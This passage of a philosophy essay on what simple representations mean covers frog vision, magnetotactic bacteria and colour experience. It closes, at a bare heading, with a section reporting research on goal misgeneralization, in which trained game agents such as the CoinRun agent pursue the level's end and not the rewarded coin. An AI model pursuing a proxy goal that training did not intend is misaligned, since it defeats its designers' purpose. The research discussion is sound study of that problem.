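Suppose biologists knew which cells fire, what makes them fire, what the firing does, and how each step helped the frog's ancestors. Neander would still say that the frog sees a pellet correctly, and Withrington would still say that it mistakes the pellet for prey. They already agree that the pellet sets off the cell, that the cell can't detect nourishment, and that frogs evolved the cell because it helped them to eat, but they disagree about which of these facts determines content.

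Separating the properties in an experiment wouldn't help decide between the theories either, because they all predict the same result. If a researcher raised frogs among flies that had no food value, the cells would fire, and the frogs would snap at the flies and go hungry.

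## The magnetic bacterium: magnetic field, direction or oxygen-free water

Most of the rival answers about what the frog represents concerned one object, the thing flying past. For certain bacteria that live in mud and pond water, the candidates are in different places: the magnetic field around the bacterium, a magnetic pole far away, and, somewhere below, water that the bacterium can live in.

### A compass needle that turns the cell

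These *magnetotactic* bacteria contain magnetosomes, small structures that hold crystals of the magnetic mineral magnetite. According to LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Magnetosomes*, there are 15 to 20 crystals, which together act like a compass needle. The Earth's magnetic field turns the chain of crystals, and the rest of the cell turns with it. The bacterium then swims along the field line.

In the northern hemisphere, the Earth's magnetic field lines slope down towards the north, so a bacterium that swims north along them also swims down. *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981) explains that this slope directs the bacteria towards the mud. The water there contains much less oxygen than the water at the surface. In the southern hemisphere, the lines slope down towards the south and the bacteria usually swim south, so they also swim down.

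Dretske made these bacteria famous among philosophers in 1986. He imagined moving a southern bacterium to the North Atlantic, in a passage quoted in the philosopher Robert Cummins's *Covariance III*. The bacterium keeps swimming towards magnetic south, which is now upwards, and dies in the oxygen-rich water at the surface. Dretske also imagined using a bar magnet to lead a bacterium up to its death. Microbiologists have used bar magnets to attract these bacteria and separate them from everything else in a sample.

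Whether either bacterium has made a mistake depends on what the alignment of its crystals represents.

| What the alignment represents | Bacterium moved to the other hemisphere | Bacterium led upwards by a bar magnet |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the local magnetic field | Correct | Correct |
| Direction of the Earth's magnetic pole | Correct | Error |
| Direction of low-oxygen water | Error | Error |

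Hussain, in a 2016 Harvard article, writes that most magnetotactic bacteria need little or no oxygen and that they look for the place where the level is best, whereas Dretske described them as able to live only without oxygen. They also respond to oxygen itself: the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) reports that northern bacteria in the laboratory react to high oxygen levels by swimming north. The chain of crystals gives the cell a line to swim along, so it doesn't have to search in every direction, while something else in the cell registers the oxygen.

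The same release describes an exception to the hemisphere rule. In a marine pond in Falmouth, Massachusetts, researchers found a bacterium, nicknamed the barbell, that swims south in response to high oxygen. It lives alongside bacteria of the ordinary kind. Evidently a south-seeking bacterium can survive in the north, at least if it is native there. We can't infer from this what would happen to Dretske's transplanted bacterium, but it makes "this way to low-oxygen water" a doubtful reading of the alignment in some species.

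One might also deny that the crystals represent anything, since they turn the cell mechanically and no other part of the cell has to respond to their position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that this may be true of bacteria but points out that the question of what is represented also arises for human vision. When someone sees a chair across the room, light reaches their eyes and cells fire in their retinas, but the person represents a solid object some distance away. Otherwise they wouldn't try to walk over and sit on it. A theory of content has to explain why the person represents the chair rather than the light or the retinal activity, and the bacterium is a simple case for testing such a theory.

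### Dretske on information and error

On Dretske's 1981 theory, a signal carries information only about what it makes certain. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defends this requirement by considering what would happen if a probability of 90% were enough. A signal could then make each of two independent facts 91% likely, but both together only about 83% likely, so it would carry each piece of information without carrying the pair. Information could also be lost along a chain. If C makes B 91% likely and B makes A 91% likely, C may make A less than 90% likely. C would then carry the information about B, and B the information about A, but C would not carry the information about A. Dretske thinks that a perfect copy of a copy should still carry the original information, and calls this the *xerox principle*.

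He also argues that any lower threshold would cut the link between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know it is red just from knowing what was in the bag.

This certainty is relative to *channel conditions*, the circumstances we treat as fixed. A voltmeter carries information about voltage provided its spring hasn't broken. For a northern bacterium, the channel conditions might include being in the northern hemisphere, above the mud, with no magnets nearby. Under these conditions, the alignment of the crystals makes it certain that low-oxygen water lies ahead. The water doesn't turn the crystals, but Dretske required only that the connection not be a coincidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats his example of a neighbourhood where the doorbell rings only when a visitor presses it. If people start making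 doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels ring them, the sound no longer carries the information that someone is at the door.

A bar magnet has the same effect as the squirrels. The alignment no longer carries information about low-oxygen water, but it doesn't carry false information either, because on this theory there is no such thing. Dretske says false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. So far, then, the theory allows the bacterium to lack information but not to be wrong.

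A signal makes many things certain, so the theory also needs a rule for choosing which of them is the content. As Cummins presents the theory, the content is the piece of information that isn't nested in any other. The bacterium's alignment carries information about the local field and, because of how the field slopes, about the water too. The information about the water is nested in the information about the field, so this rule seems to make the field the content, and the displaced bacterium would then be representing the field correctly.

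Dretske's 1981 remedy was to let learning fix what a state means, so that later misapplications count as errors. If a child who has learned what birds are calls an aeroplane a bird, the child has a false belief. Learning can also separate properties that always occurred together in the lessons. Every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, but a child who has learned "water" won't apply the word to rust, which also contains them.

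That doesn't help with a bacterium that hasn't learned anything, and Cummins makes the same complaint about innate representations in general. He also doubts that learners ever reach the perfect reliability the theory requires, so if only perfect training counts as learning, there may be no learning at all.

In 1986 Dretske gave a new account of meaning based on functions. On this account, a state means that something is so if the state's function is to indicate how things stand, and it does this partly by occurring when that thing is so. Suppose a fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in a tank. If somebody fills the tank with water, the gauge still reads "full", but it is wrong.

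Whether the transplanted bacterium misrepresents depends on how we describe the function of its crystals. On what Cummins calls the liberal reading, their function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water, so the bacterium misrepresents. On the conservative reading, they indicate the direction of the surrounding field, and hardly anything could make them wrong except a loss of magnetic polarity or an obstacle that stopped them turning. Dretske saw no principled way to choose, because selection favoured both finding the right water and following the field, which was how the bacteria found it. He therefore concluded that the bacterium isn't a clear case of misrepresentation.

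### More than one route to the water

Dretske thought that a more complicated organism could escape this problem. A bacterium might have both magnetic crystals and a temperature sensor. Surface water is usually warmer, so moving towards colder water is another way of avoiding oxygen. An internal device, R, changes the bacterium's direction in response to either the crystals or the sensor. Because either can set R off, its state doesn't reliably indicate anything about the magnetic field or the temperature. When conditions are good, it does indicate the direction of oxygen-free water.

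Suppose the crystals cause 60% of R's responses and the temperature sensor causes the other 40%. The best single guess about the cause is then right only 60% of the time. "Oxygen-free water is that way" could be right every time, but so could "either the crystals have turned or the temperature has changed", and a determined critic can say that R represents this disjunction.

Dretske answered that the organism must also be able to learn. Suppose conditioning can attach R to new cues, such as a taste or a change in the light. The list of cues then keeps growing, while the need that R serves stays the same. If R has one function throughout, that function can't be to indicate any particular list of cues, so it must be to indicate the condition they are all signs of. Dretske therefore denied determinate content to simple organisms. A bacterium that has only one fixed cue for the right water has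 nothing that would make its state about the water rather than the cue.

The repair is based on a real difference, since an animal that replaces a misleading cue with a better one behaves as if the cues were only a means to something else. But the philosopher Barry Loewer objected in 1987 that learning stops at death, so every animal still ends up with a finite list of cues. Dretske could reply that the cues that matter are those the animal could have learned. Loewer wasn't sure this would work, and it would require some way of deciding which of the countless possible lessons matter.

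Even if the reply succeeds, it only shifts the content from the cues to something more distant, and several candidates remain. Colder water and downward-sloping field lines are signs of low oxygen, but also of deeper water and nearby mud. Conditioning might rule some of these out. If a cue led the bacterium down into oxygen-rich water, the harm might make it stop using the cue. It is harder to see how learning could separate "water with little oxygen" from "water I can live in", since the same harm would correct a mistake about either. Cummins raises a similar problem with an animal whose state responds to both mice and shrews. Having many routes to mice doesn't show that the state represents "mice" rather than "mice or shrews".

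Cummins also argues that this solution doesn't depend on functions. Dretske rejects the field as R's content because R wouldn't vary reliably with the field even in ideal conditions, and one can say that without mentioning functions. He seems right about the two-sensor case, but less so about learning, where Dretske relies on R continuing to serve the same need.

Real magnetotactic bacteria sense how much oxygen there is where they are, but this doesn't give them the second route that Dretske wanted, because it doesn't tell them which direction to go. They still have only one route to the direction of better water, so Dretske's verdict on them would stand.

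The biggest problem with the 1986 theory is its implication that anything innate that can't learn new routes has no determinate content, which would include much of perception if some perceptual systems are fixed at birth. In 1988 Dretske dropped the learning requirement except for content that explains behaviour. In Stich's summary of the later theory, conditioning connects an internal state to a movement because the state indicates something, and indicating that thing then becomes the state's function. That may explain how an animal's beliefs come to guide what it does. But once content no longer requires learning, it is again unclear why an innate state represents a distant object and not a nearer sign of it.

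### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to explain error without functions or a special learning period. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he published the idea in 1987 and refined it in 1990. Suppose seeing mice causes a person's mental state MOUSE, and seeing shrews sometimes causes it too, but only because shrews look like mice. If mice didn't cause MOUSE, shrews wouldn't either. But if shrews stopped causing MOUSE because the person learned to recognise them, mice would still cause it. The shrew connection depends on the mouse connection and not the other way round, so MOUSE means *mouse*, and applying it to a shrew is an error.

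Cummins objects that the result depends on where we imagine breaking the connections. Mice produce a mousy look, which produces MOUSE, and shrews produce the same look. If the look stopped producing MOUSE, neither animal would cause MOUSE. If a disease changed the appearance of mice, shrews would still cause MOUSE. Fodor gets the asymmetry only by breaking the mouse connection between the look and MOUSE, and the shrew connection between shrews and the look. Cummins admits that Fodor could stipulate this, but doubts that such a carefully arranged pair of conditionals explains why MOUSE means what it does.

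In the bacterium's case, the Earth's magnetic pole corresponds to the mouse, the bar magnet to the shrew, and the local field to the mousy look. The pole and the magnet would each still turn the crystals without the other, so neither connection depends on the other. But if the local field stopped turning the crystals, neither the pole nor the magnet would affect them. Both connections therefore depend on the one between the local field and the crystals, so the theory seems to make the local field the content, in which case the bacterium in front of the magnet has made no mistake.

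Low-oxygen water is an even worse candidate. It doesn't turn the crystals, so a theory about what causes a state can't include it. Bacteria with these crystals survived because following the field led them to the right water, but Fodor can't appeal to that history. He insists that the dependence must hold among the organism's present dispositions, however it acquired them.

A defender could accept that the bacterium represents the local field and is almost never wrong. That is consistent, but it means giving up the hope of using the theory to identify an error here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that Fodor's laws apply to "intact" perceivers, which presumably means those whose perceptual systems work properly. If so, his theory may need an account of functions after all.

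### Accepting several contents

None of these theories gives the bacterium one content that everyone would accept. Daniel Dennett concluded that nature leaves functions and meanings indeterminate, and that both depend on how we interpret a system. In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman (2021) defends the less sceptical view that a simple state can really have several contents, each fixed by a condition that helped its ancestors to succeed.

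This doesn't mean the state could represent anything. Bergman compares the state to a vague word such as "bald", which has no exact boundary but clearly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair. On this view, the bacterium's alignment could represent the direction of the field and of suitable water, but not of the nearest bar magnet, since finding magnets never helped its ancestors.

Bergman's main argument, which develops one of David Papineau's, starts from a disagreement: philosophers can't agree even on which content a successful theory should assign. Some want contents that make sense of an organism's behaviour, which for the bacterium favours the oxygen-free water. Others want contents that reflect what the organism can detect, which favours the magnetic field. Bergman thinks the best explanation of the disagreement is that both sides have identified something real. Long disagreements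 can have other causes, but here the two sides largely accept the same facts about the organism.

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, sets two conditions that any such theory has to meet. *Extensional adequacy* requires it to account well for the contents that people attribute before they have a theory. *Theoretical adequacy* requires it to account well for the jobs that content is supposed to do, of which Bergman discusses three:

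- **Normativity:** content sets a standard that a state can fail to meet. With several contents there are several standards. Near a bar magnet, the bacterium meets the one for the field and fails the one for the water.
- **Rationalization:** content makes sense of behaviour. Swimming along the line makes good sense if there is suitable water at the end of it.
- **Indication:** the state carries information about what it represents. The alignment raises the probability of both candidates, though it is more closely tied to the field.

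The candidates also have to be compatible. A single state couldn't indicate both "low-oxygen water is that way" and "low-oxygen water is not that way", and attributing both contents to it couldn't make sense of behaviour. The field and the water are compatible because they normally lie in the same direction.

One objection is that representing correctly means representing truly, and that a representation can't be true in some respects and not others. Bergman replies that correctness and truth may differ, especially for states that aren't like sentences, but concedes that how we call sentences true still needs some explaining.

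A more practical objection is that cognitive science seems to need sharper contents. Scientists usually say that a state represents one particular thing, which needs explaining if content is really multiple. Bergman borrows an answer from the philosopher Frances Egan, who regards attributions of content as tools that researchers choose to suit their purposes. Someone studying how an organism processes signals will mention the field, and someone studying how it survives will mention the water. For Bergman, each description is a convenient shorthand for part of the full set of contents, though Egan doesn't think there is a full set. In a comment on The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan argues that informational and teleological theories don't give mental representations contents as specific as people assume they have.

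Bergman's answer seems good enough for the bacterium. The magnetic field predicts where a magnet will lead it, the oxygen-free water explains why the crystals were worth having, and biologists don't have to choose between them in their explanations. The answer is less satisfying for counting errors, because a researcher measuring how often an animal misperceives something will get a different figure for each content. Bergman can tell researchers to state which standard they are using, but then they are choosing the content, which the theory was meant to determine.

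Bergman leaves two other difficulties open. The simplest version of the theory also counts the image on a frog's retina as a content, which almost nobody finds plausible. Bergman doesn't decide whether to accept this or narrow the theory. He also gives up much of the comparison with vague words, because each candidate content is either on the list or not, whereas there seems to be no sharp line even between acceptable and unacceptable ways of making "tall" precise.

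Human beliefs are a harder case, since most people think a belief about the weather has one content and that they know what it is. In 2021 Bergman argued that the indeterminacy doesn't extend to beliefs, because we use beliefs in inferences. Manolo Martínez gives a counterexample, the belief that there was food inside the Pinatubo volcano during an eruption. Nobody could have acted successfully on such a belief, so past success doesn't seem to determine what it means. Bergman expects teleosemantics can deal with such beliefs but hasn't yet shown how.

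## Colour vision: tracking one property and representing another

Philosophers can judge what a frog or a bacterium represents only from the outside, but they can also examine colour vision through their own experience. Many conclude that colour experience represents something quite unlike the property that triggers it. If they are right, a state can track a property reliably and usefully without representing it.

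### What the eye responds to

The human retina contains one type of rod, which works in dim light, and three types of cone, which need brighter light. Gatzia's *Reliable color misrepresentation and color vision* gives peak sensitivities of about 420, 534 and 564 nanometres for the cones and about 498 for the rods.

A single type of receptor can't distinguish a change in wavelength from a change in brightness, so colour vision depends on comparing signals from different types. Suppose one receptor absorbs 50% of light at 530 nanometres and 25% at 600. It will absorb 50 units from either 100 units of light at 530 or 200 units at 600. A second receptor that absorbs 20% at 530 and 60% at 600 will absorb 20 units from the first light and 120 from the second, so the two receptors together can distinguish lights that the first can't.

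The light that reaches the eye depends on both the surface and the illumination. A surface's *reflectance* is the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength, and the light that leaves the surface is the illumination multiplied by the reflectance. The visual system partly compensates for changes in illumination, which is why a strawberry looks red both at noon and in the evening.

Colour vision tracks how surfaces reflect light, but only roughly, because three cone signals can't record a whole reflectance curve, and surfaces with different curves can look the same. The philosophers Alex Byrne and David Hilbert identify colours with types of reflectance, each of which can include many curves.

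### Why colours seem to be something else

Violet looks more like red than like yellow. But Mendelovici and Bourget (2020) point out in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality* that the reflectances behind our experiences of red and violet are each more like the one for yellow than like each other. Purple also looks like a mixture of two colours and blue doesn't, but nothing in the reflectances corresponds to that difference. If the colours we experience and reflectances have different patterns of resemblance, they can't be the same properties.

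A defender of the reflectance view could reply that surfaces resemble each other in many respects. Red and violet surfaces may have similar effects on later comparisons between the cone signals, and colour experience might represent that similarity. This restores the right order, but only by grouping reflectances according to their effects on human eyes. The defender then has to explain why red looks like a property of the tomato alone.

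The colour an object appears to have also differs in quality from the reflectance that vision tracks. A ripe tomato seems to have a simple red spread over its skin, not a set of percentages of light reflected at different wavelengths. Chalmers calls such colours *Edenic*, meaning that they are exactly as they appear to be. Mendelovici and Bourget add that someone who sees a particular shade of blue can't infer the surface's reflectance from the experience, and doesn't behave as if they had represented it.

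A tracking theorist could reply that colour experience may represent reflectance under an unfamiliar guise, just as a person can think about water without thinking of it as H2O. Mendelovici and Bourget object that the guise alone would then explain what we seem to see. A tracking theorist could also accept that tomatoes really have a simple property of redness and that vision tracks it, as the philosopher John Campbell's view of colour would allow. That removes the mismatch, but it adds a property to surfaces that isn't part of physics.

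Taste raises the same problem. Aspartame tastes very different from some molecules with the same atoms in a slightly different spatial arrangement, while many different compounds taste bitter.

Jakab notes in *Reflectance physicalism about color* that the same surface often looks different in colour to two people with normal colour vision, even in the same conditions. If each precise colour is a type of reflectance, it is hard to say which of them sees the surface correctly.

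### Wrong in the same way every time

If nothing has the simple colours we seem to see, then every experience of a red tomato is mistaken in the same way. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, calls this *reliable misrepresentation*. She compares it to a university entrance test that gives the same people about the same scores each time but doesn't measure their aptitude. The scores might track something else, such as parents' income.

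Mendelovici doesn't need to show that colours are unreal. Her argument requires only that they might be:

1. An experience could represent a property that nothing has, and still occur reliably in the presence of some other property. Colour experiences might represent simple colours and track reflectances.
2. Such an experience could be very useful. If your car always looks red to you, you can find it in a car park whether or not it is red.
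3. Tracking theories say that a state represents whatever it tracks under certain favourable conditions. Depending on the theory, these are the conditions in which the state is useful, those in which it helped the animal's ancestors, or those in which its strongest cause operates.
4. Colour experiences track reflectances under all these conditions. The theories therefore imply that the experiences represent reflectances, and do so correctly.
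5. So the theories rule out the error in step 1 before anyone has investigated whether it occurs.

Teleosemantics allows a small gap between what an experience tracks and what it represents. If our ancestors' surroundings had simple colours that have since vanished, our experiences would still represent those colours and would now be wrong. But they would still help us find fruit by tracking reflectances, so after enough selection our descendants' experiences would represent reflectances and be right, even if colours looked the same to them as they do to us.

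Fodor's theory has a different difficulty. For an experience to represent simple red, reflectances must trigger it only because simple red would. But if nothing is simply red, reflectances trigger the experience without simple red playing any part. Fodor could appeal to a law linking simple red to the experience, even though nothing falls under that law. Mendelovici sees no reason to think this link would be stronger than the actual link with reflectance.

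The disjunction problem, by contrast, concerns occasional errors, such as mistaking a cow for a horse at night. Tracking theories handle these by defining a state's content as what it tracks in good conditions and attributing the errors to bad conditions. That strategy can't explain a useful colour error that occurs in good light and healthy eyes. According to Mendelovici, tracking theories allow a state to be false only when something else has also gone wrong.

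Mendelovici gives two reasons to count this as a fault, one of which concerns explanation. People can pick out a dictionary in a dark room by how heavy it feels, but they may also wrongly infer that it would be hard to lift on the moon. Perhaps they track a relation between the dictionary and the Earth but represent heaviness as belonging to the dictionary alone. The tracking would then explain their success in the dark room, and the misrepresentation would explain their mistake about the moon. She doesn't insist that this account is right, only that a theory of content shouldn't exclude it in advance.

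The other is that we could settle an old dispute about colour too easily. People have useful experiences of redness. If useful experiences must represent properties that things really have, then some things are red, and we would have proved this without examining a coloured surface.

The conclusion is less surprising, however, if "redness" means whatever property the experience tracks. A tracking theorist can then accept that redness exists and leave physicists to discover what it is. The conclusion is alarming only if redness has to be the simple quality, which the tracking theorist denies we represent. This reason therefore depends heavily on the earlier claim about how colours seem.

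### How much error teleosemantics allows

Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that teleosemantics allows a great deal of systematic error. Short appendages at a cockroach's rear sense moving air, and a fast enough gust sets off neurons that make the cockroach flee. On Artiga's account, the firing means that a predator is near, although most of the time there probably isn't one. Selection kept the mechanism because predators were there often enough. Similarly, a toad raised in a laboratory on moving pellets could misrepresent them as flies all its life, and if flies died out, every toad would be making this kind of error.

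Mendelovici originally counted a representation as reliably wrong if it was wrong most or all of the time, which seems to cover the cockroach. In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (2016), she accepts Artiga's suggestion that the representation must always be wrong. The cases that matter to her argument, which she calls *clean*, are also useful, stable over generations, and the result of a strong causal link.

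Artiga agrees that teleosemantics can't allow these cases, because if selection kept a state because of one property, the state can't represent a different one. But he thinks this only restates the theory, so it is no objection. Mendelovici answers that a theory's consequences can be unacceptable even if they follow directly from it. She compares teleosemantics to a theory on which a person imagines something if and only if it is true. That theory makes it trivial that whatever the person imagines is true, but this is no reason to believe it.

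Artiga and Mendelovici also disagree about whether represented properties must once have existed. Artiga cites scientists who doubt that humans evolved a fear of spiders, because only 0.1% of spider species are poisonous. He takes them to assume that evolution could have given us a representation of poisonous spiders only if there were enough such spiders to matter. Mendelovici replies that selection requires a representation to be useful, and that an inaccurate representation can be useful. She seems right about what selection requires in general, but teleosemanticists also hold that usefulness fixes content, which is the claim in dispute.

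Artiga also suggests that if scientists found that colour experiences tracked nothing, teleosemanticists could say that these experiences represent nothing, and so misrepresent nothing. Mendelovici objects that nobody could then think "there are no colours" if it were true, because nobody would have a concept of colour. Artiga's option also doesn't cover the case in which colour experiences track reflectance.

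Much of this disagreement is about evidence. Artiga denies that introspection reveals what experiences represent, because on his theory their content depends on what selection favoured in the past. Mendelovici points out that tracking theorists rely on some independent knowledge of content. They regard the disjunction problem as a problem because they already know that HORSE doesn't mean "horse or cow on a dark night". This is a good reply to anyone who uses the theory alone to determine what we represent. But it takes much less insight to know that HORSE excludes cows than to know that an experience of red represents a simple quality.

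### From a possible error to an actual one

Gatzia goes further than Mendelovici and argues that colour experiences do reliably misrepresent. Byrne and Hilbert had written that it would be embarrassing for their view if detecting reflectance weren't a function of colour vision. Gatzia argues that it isn't, because evolution favoured making objects visible against their backgrounds, which requires contrast rather than accurate colours.

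Some of the evidence comes from how rods and cones work together. As the light fades, vision shifts from cones to rods, which respond best to shorter wavelengths, so a blue object looks brighter than a red one that looked equally bright by day. Gatzia also describes the mantis shrimp, which has up to twelve types of photoreceptor but does badly at telling colours apart. Having many types of receptor evidently doesn't show that an eye evolved to detect colours.

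Gatzia argues more broadly that vision can't recover the properties of surfaces, because the light at the eye mixes the effects of surface and illumination. Gatzia favours a theory from the neuroscientist Dale Purves and colleagues, on which colour experiences instead reflect how often patterns of light occurred in our evolutionary past and which responses to them proved useful. The experiences are therefore consistent without tracking colour or any other property of objects.

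This evidence counts against comparing the eye to a simple colour meter, but it less clearly shows that colour experiences are in error. Even if vision evolved to create contrast, it could still get many colours right. To show otherwise, Gatzia also needs a view of what colour experiences represent. The mixing of surface and illumination doesn't rule out a rough estimate of reflectance either. An experience that regularly occurs with strawberries and not with blueberries depends on some difference between them, so it tracks that difference in the loose sense.

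### Two things people call representation

Neander's theory implies that colour experiences represent reflectances, a view Mendelovici and Bourget reject. She accepts that the similarities among colour experiences don't match those among reflectances. But the visual system has the function of responding to reflectances, and on her theory that function determines what the experiences represent. She calls these reflectances "kolors", and allows that the word "red" and the concept of red may stand for something else.

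Mendelovici and Bourget raise a further problem about colours that our ancestors never saw, perhaps including some neon ones. Neander has a second rule for systems whose internal similarities mirror those in the world. Under this rule, a place in the system can have a content even if nothing has occupied it before. Because of the mismatch, the rule doesn't apply to colour, so the theory can't explain how anyone represents a new shade.

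Neander chooses between possible contents by asking which fit the best scientific explanations of how a system processes information. Two of her principles are that perception must be causally sensitive to whatever it represents, and that visual content must come from processing signals in the retina. Mendelovici and Bourget think these may be good principles for cognitive science, but they object that anyone who accepts them has already accepted something close to a causal theory, so the principles can't be neutral evidence for one.

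Mendelovici and Bourget suspect that the aboutness people notice in their own minds when they recall a beach or imagine walking on Mars is different from whatever cognitive scientists refer to when they say that a brain state represents an edge or a worm. Neander assumes that the two are the same. Mendelovici and Bourget think that her theory fails to explain aboutness but may explain the scientists' notion very well.

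This also matters for the frog and the bacterium. If their states represent only in the scientists' sense, the contents of those states might be somewhat indeterminate without this implying that the contents of human thoughts are too. The colour case makes it risky to assume that explaining one kind of representation will explain the other. It doesn't prove that the two are separate, since a defender of Neander can still deny that introspection shows what experiences represent.

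### Content from conscious experience

The *phenomenal intentionality theory* starts from conscious experience instead of tracking. "Phenomenal" refers to what an experience is like for the person who has it, and "intentionality" is the philosophers' word for aboutness. On this theory, having an experience with a certain reddish character is enough to represent red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three versions:

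- **Weak:** some states are about things because of their conscious character.
- **Moderate:** all aboutness either comes directly from conscious experience or depends at least partly on it.
- **Strong:** all aboutness comes directly from conscious experience.

Most supporters accept at least the moderate version. The theory fits the colour case easily, because the content of an experience matches how things seem, whether or not the world is that way. It can therefore allow that all colour experiences are wrong, or that none are. It also gives a simpler answer about Swampman, the accidental copy of a person. If the copy has the same experiences as the original, it represents the same things, despite having no history.

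Some supporters also claim that consciousness explains why a thought is about rabbits and not undetached rabbit parts. This requires the two thoughts to feel different even when the words and mental images are the same, which other philosophers doubt. The philosopher Robert Wilson reported having the same thought about George Bush twice, once with sounds and images from the news and once with nothing distinctive. If the physical facts don't determine what a thought is about and consciousness does, consciousness must be something beyond the physical facts, which many philosophers won't accept.

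The theory doesn't explain consciousness itself, which leaves a physicalist with a large problem. It also has to explain how an experience connects with things outside the mind, so that the experience can refer to, or be true of, a particular tomato. In *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, Mendelovici (2023) discusses David Papineau's view that the conscious features of an experience don't by themselves determine what would make it true.

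Beliefs that nobody is currently thinking about are another difficulty. A person believes that grass is green even when asleep. Some supporters say that such a belief gets its content from a disposition to have conscious thoughts, or from its relations to conscious states. Others, including Mendelovici, deny that the belief is about anything until the person thinks it.

These answers give different results for a system that has no experience. On the strong version, none of its states are about anything. The moderate version gives the same result if a system's states can get content only from its own conscious states. But the philosopher Uriah Kriegel holds that unconscious states get their content from how an ideal rational interpreter would understand them. On his view, the relevant experiences are the interpreter's, so a system with no experience could still have states with derived content.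 The weak version also allows other sources of content, including tracking.

On every version, a system without experience could still carry information about its surroundings and use it to guide its behaviour. Cognitive scientists could study its representations, in their sense of the word, as they do with early visual processing in the brain.

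## A trained game agent: the coin or the end of the level

A researcher can change what accompanies the reward and train a new neural network from scratch. This is close to rerunning the evolution of frogs with flies that contain no food, which nobody can do.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program, the agent, to play a simple video game called CoinRun. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent sees only the pixels on the screen. It starts each level at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. The game keeps generating new levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

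In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level. The researchers tested the agent on levels where the coin lay in a random place within reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than what training rewarded.

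The coin did have some influence on the agent, which missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Agents trained with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels went for it much more reliably.

### Separating the candidates

In the training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" call for the same moves. Langosco and colleagues give a formula that shows why watching those levels can't help. It treats each possible goal R as a hypothesis and updates on the path τ that the agent takes, so that P(R | τ) is proportional to P(τ | R) × P(R). For two goals, this gives

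P(coin | τ) / P(end | τ) = [P(τ | coin) / P(τ | end)] × [P(coin) / P(end)].

If both goals make the path equally likely, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the odds stay the same however many such levels we watch. Fodor's pond has the same structure, because every small dark moving thing in it was a fly. But a single level with a moved coin can change the odds, because the two goals then make different paths likely.

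Biologists can separate properties too, as Ewert did by showing toads strips of cardboard. An experimenter studying a network can also repeat the test on exact copies, read all its weights and activations, and change how it was trained.

Moving the coin doesn't distinguish an agent that learned to run right from one that learned to run to the wall, so the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

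The agent also has a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses this estimate to adjust the *actor*, the part that chooses the moves. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent went through it. So the same training produced an actor that tracked the way to the right and a critic that tracked something about the wall.

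These tests show fairly clearly what each part responds to now. They don't show whether the critic is wrong when it gives a high estimate at a wall with no coin beside it, because that depends on what the estimate represents.

### What later work found

A few separating examples don't always fix an agent's goal, though the CoinRun result might suggest that they do. In one game from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept favouring the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

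If levels with the cheese away from the corner are rare, training can still produce a mouse that always goes to the corner. Suppose the best possible score in a level is 1, the worst is 0, and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of levels. A corner-seeking mouse loses at most 1 point in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average score is at most α below the best. Real training never finds the perfect agent, only one whose average score is within some margin ε of the best. If α is no bigger than ε, the corner-seeking mouse is within that margin, so training can settle on it.

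Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose concentrating training on levels with high *regret*, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. A corner-seeking mouse does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so it is trained on more of those levels. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. They sometimes failed in other settings, partly because the best possible score is hard to estimate. A method that only replays levels also can't find a separating level that never occurs. *Minimax Regret* also assumes that the reward is right in the unusual levels, so someone must already have decided that the goal is the cheese.

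*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the general condition *goal-environment ambiguity* and proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent with the wrong one. The proof doesn't establish which goal the agent will acquire. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) investigates that question with 108 agents trained to reach objects in small mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Some agents learned to reach only one kind of object, and others went on to learn a second. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

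The agents' choices were largely predictable, even though training had never required them to choose between objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even for features that were no longer rewarded. Reversing the two stages could change the final preferences considerably.

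Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite preference in a different maze. Their agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So agents don't seem to favour either shape or colour as a general rule. Their preference depends on the network, the features and the order of training, as well as on what was rewarded.

### What training selects for

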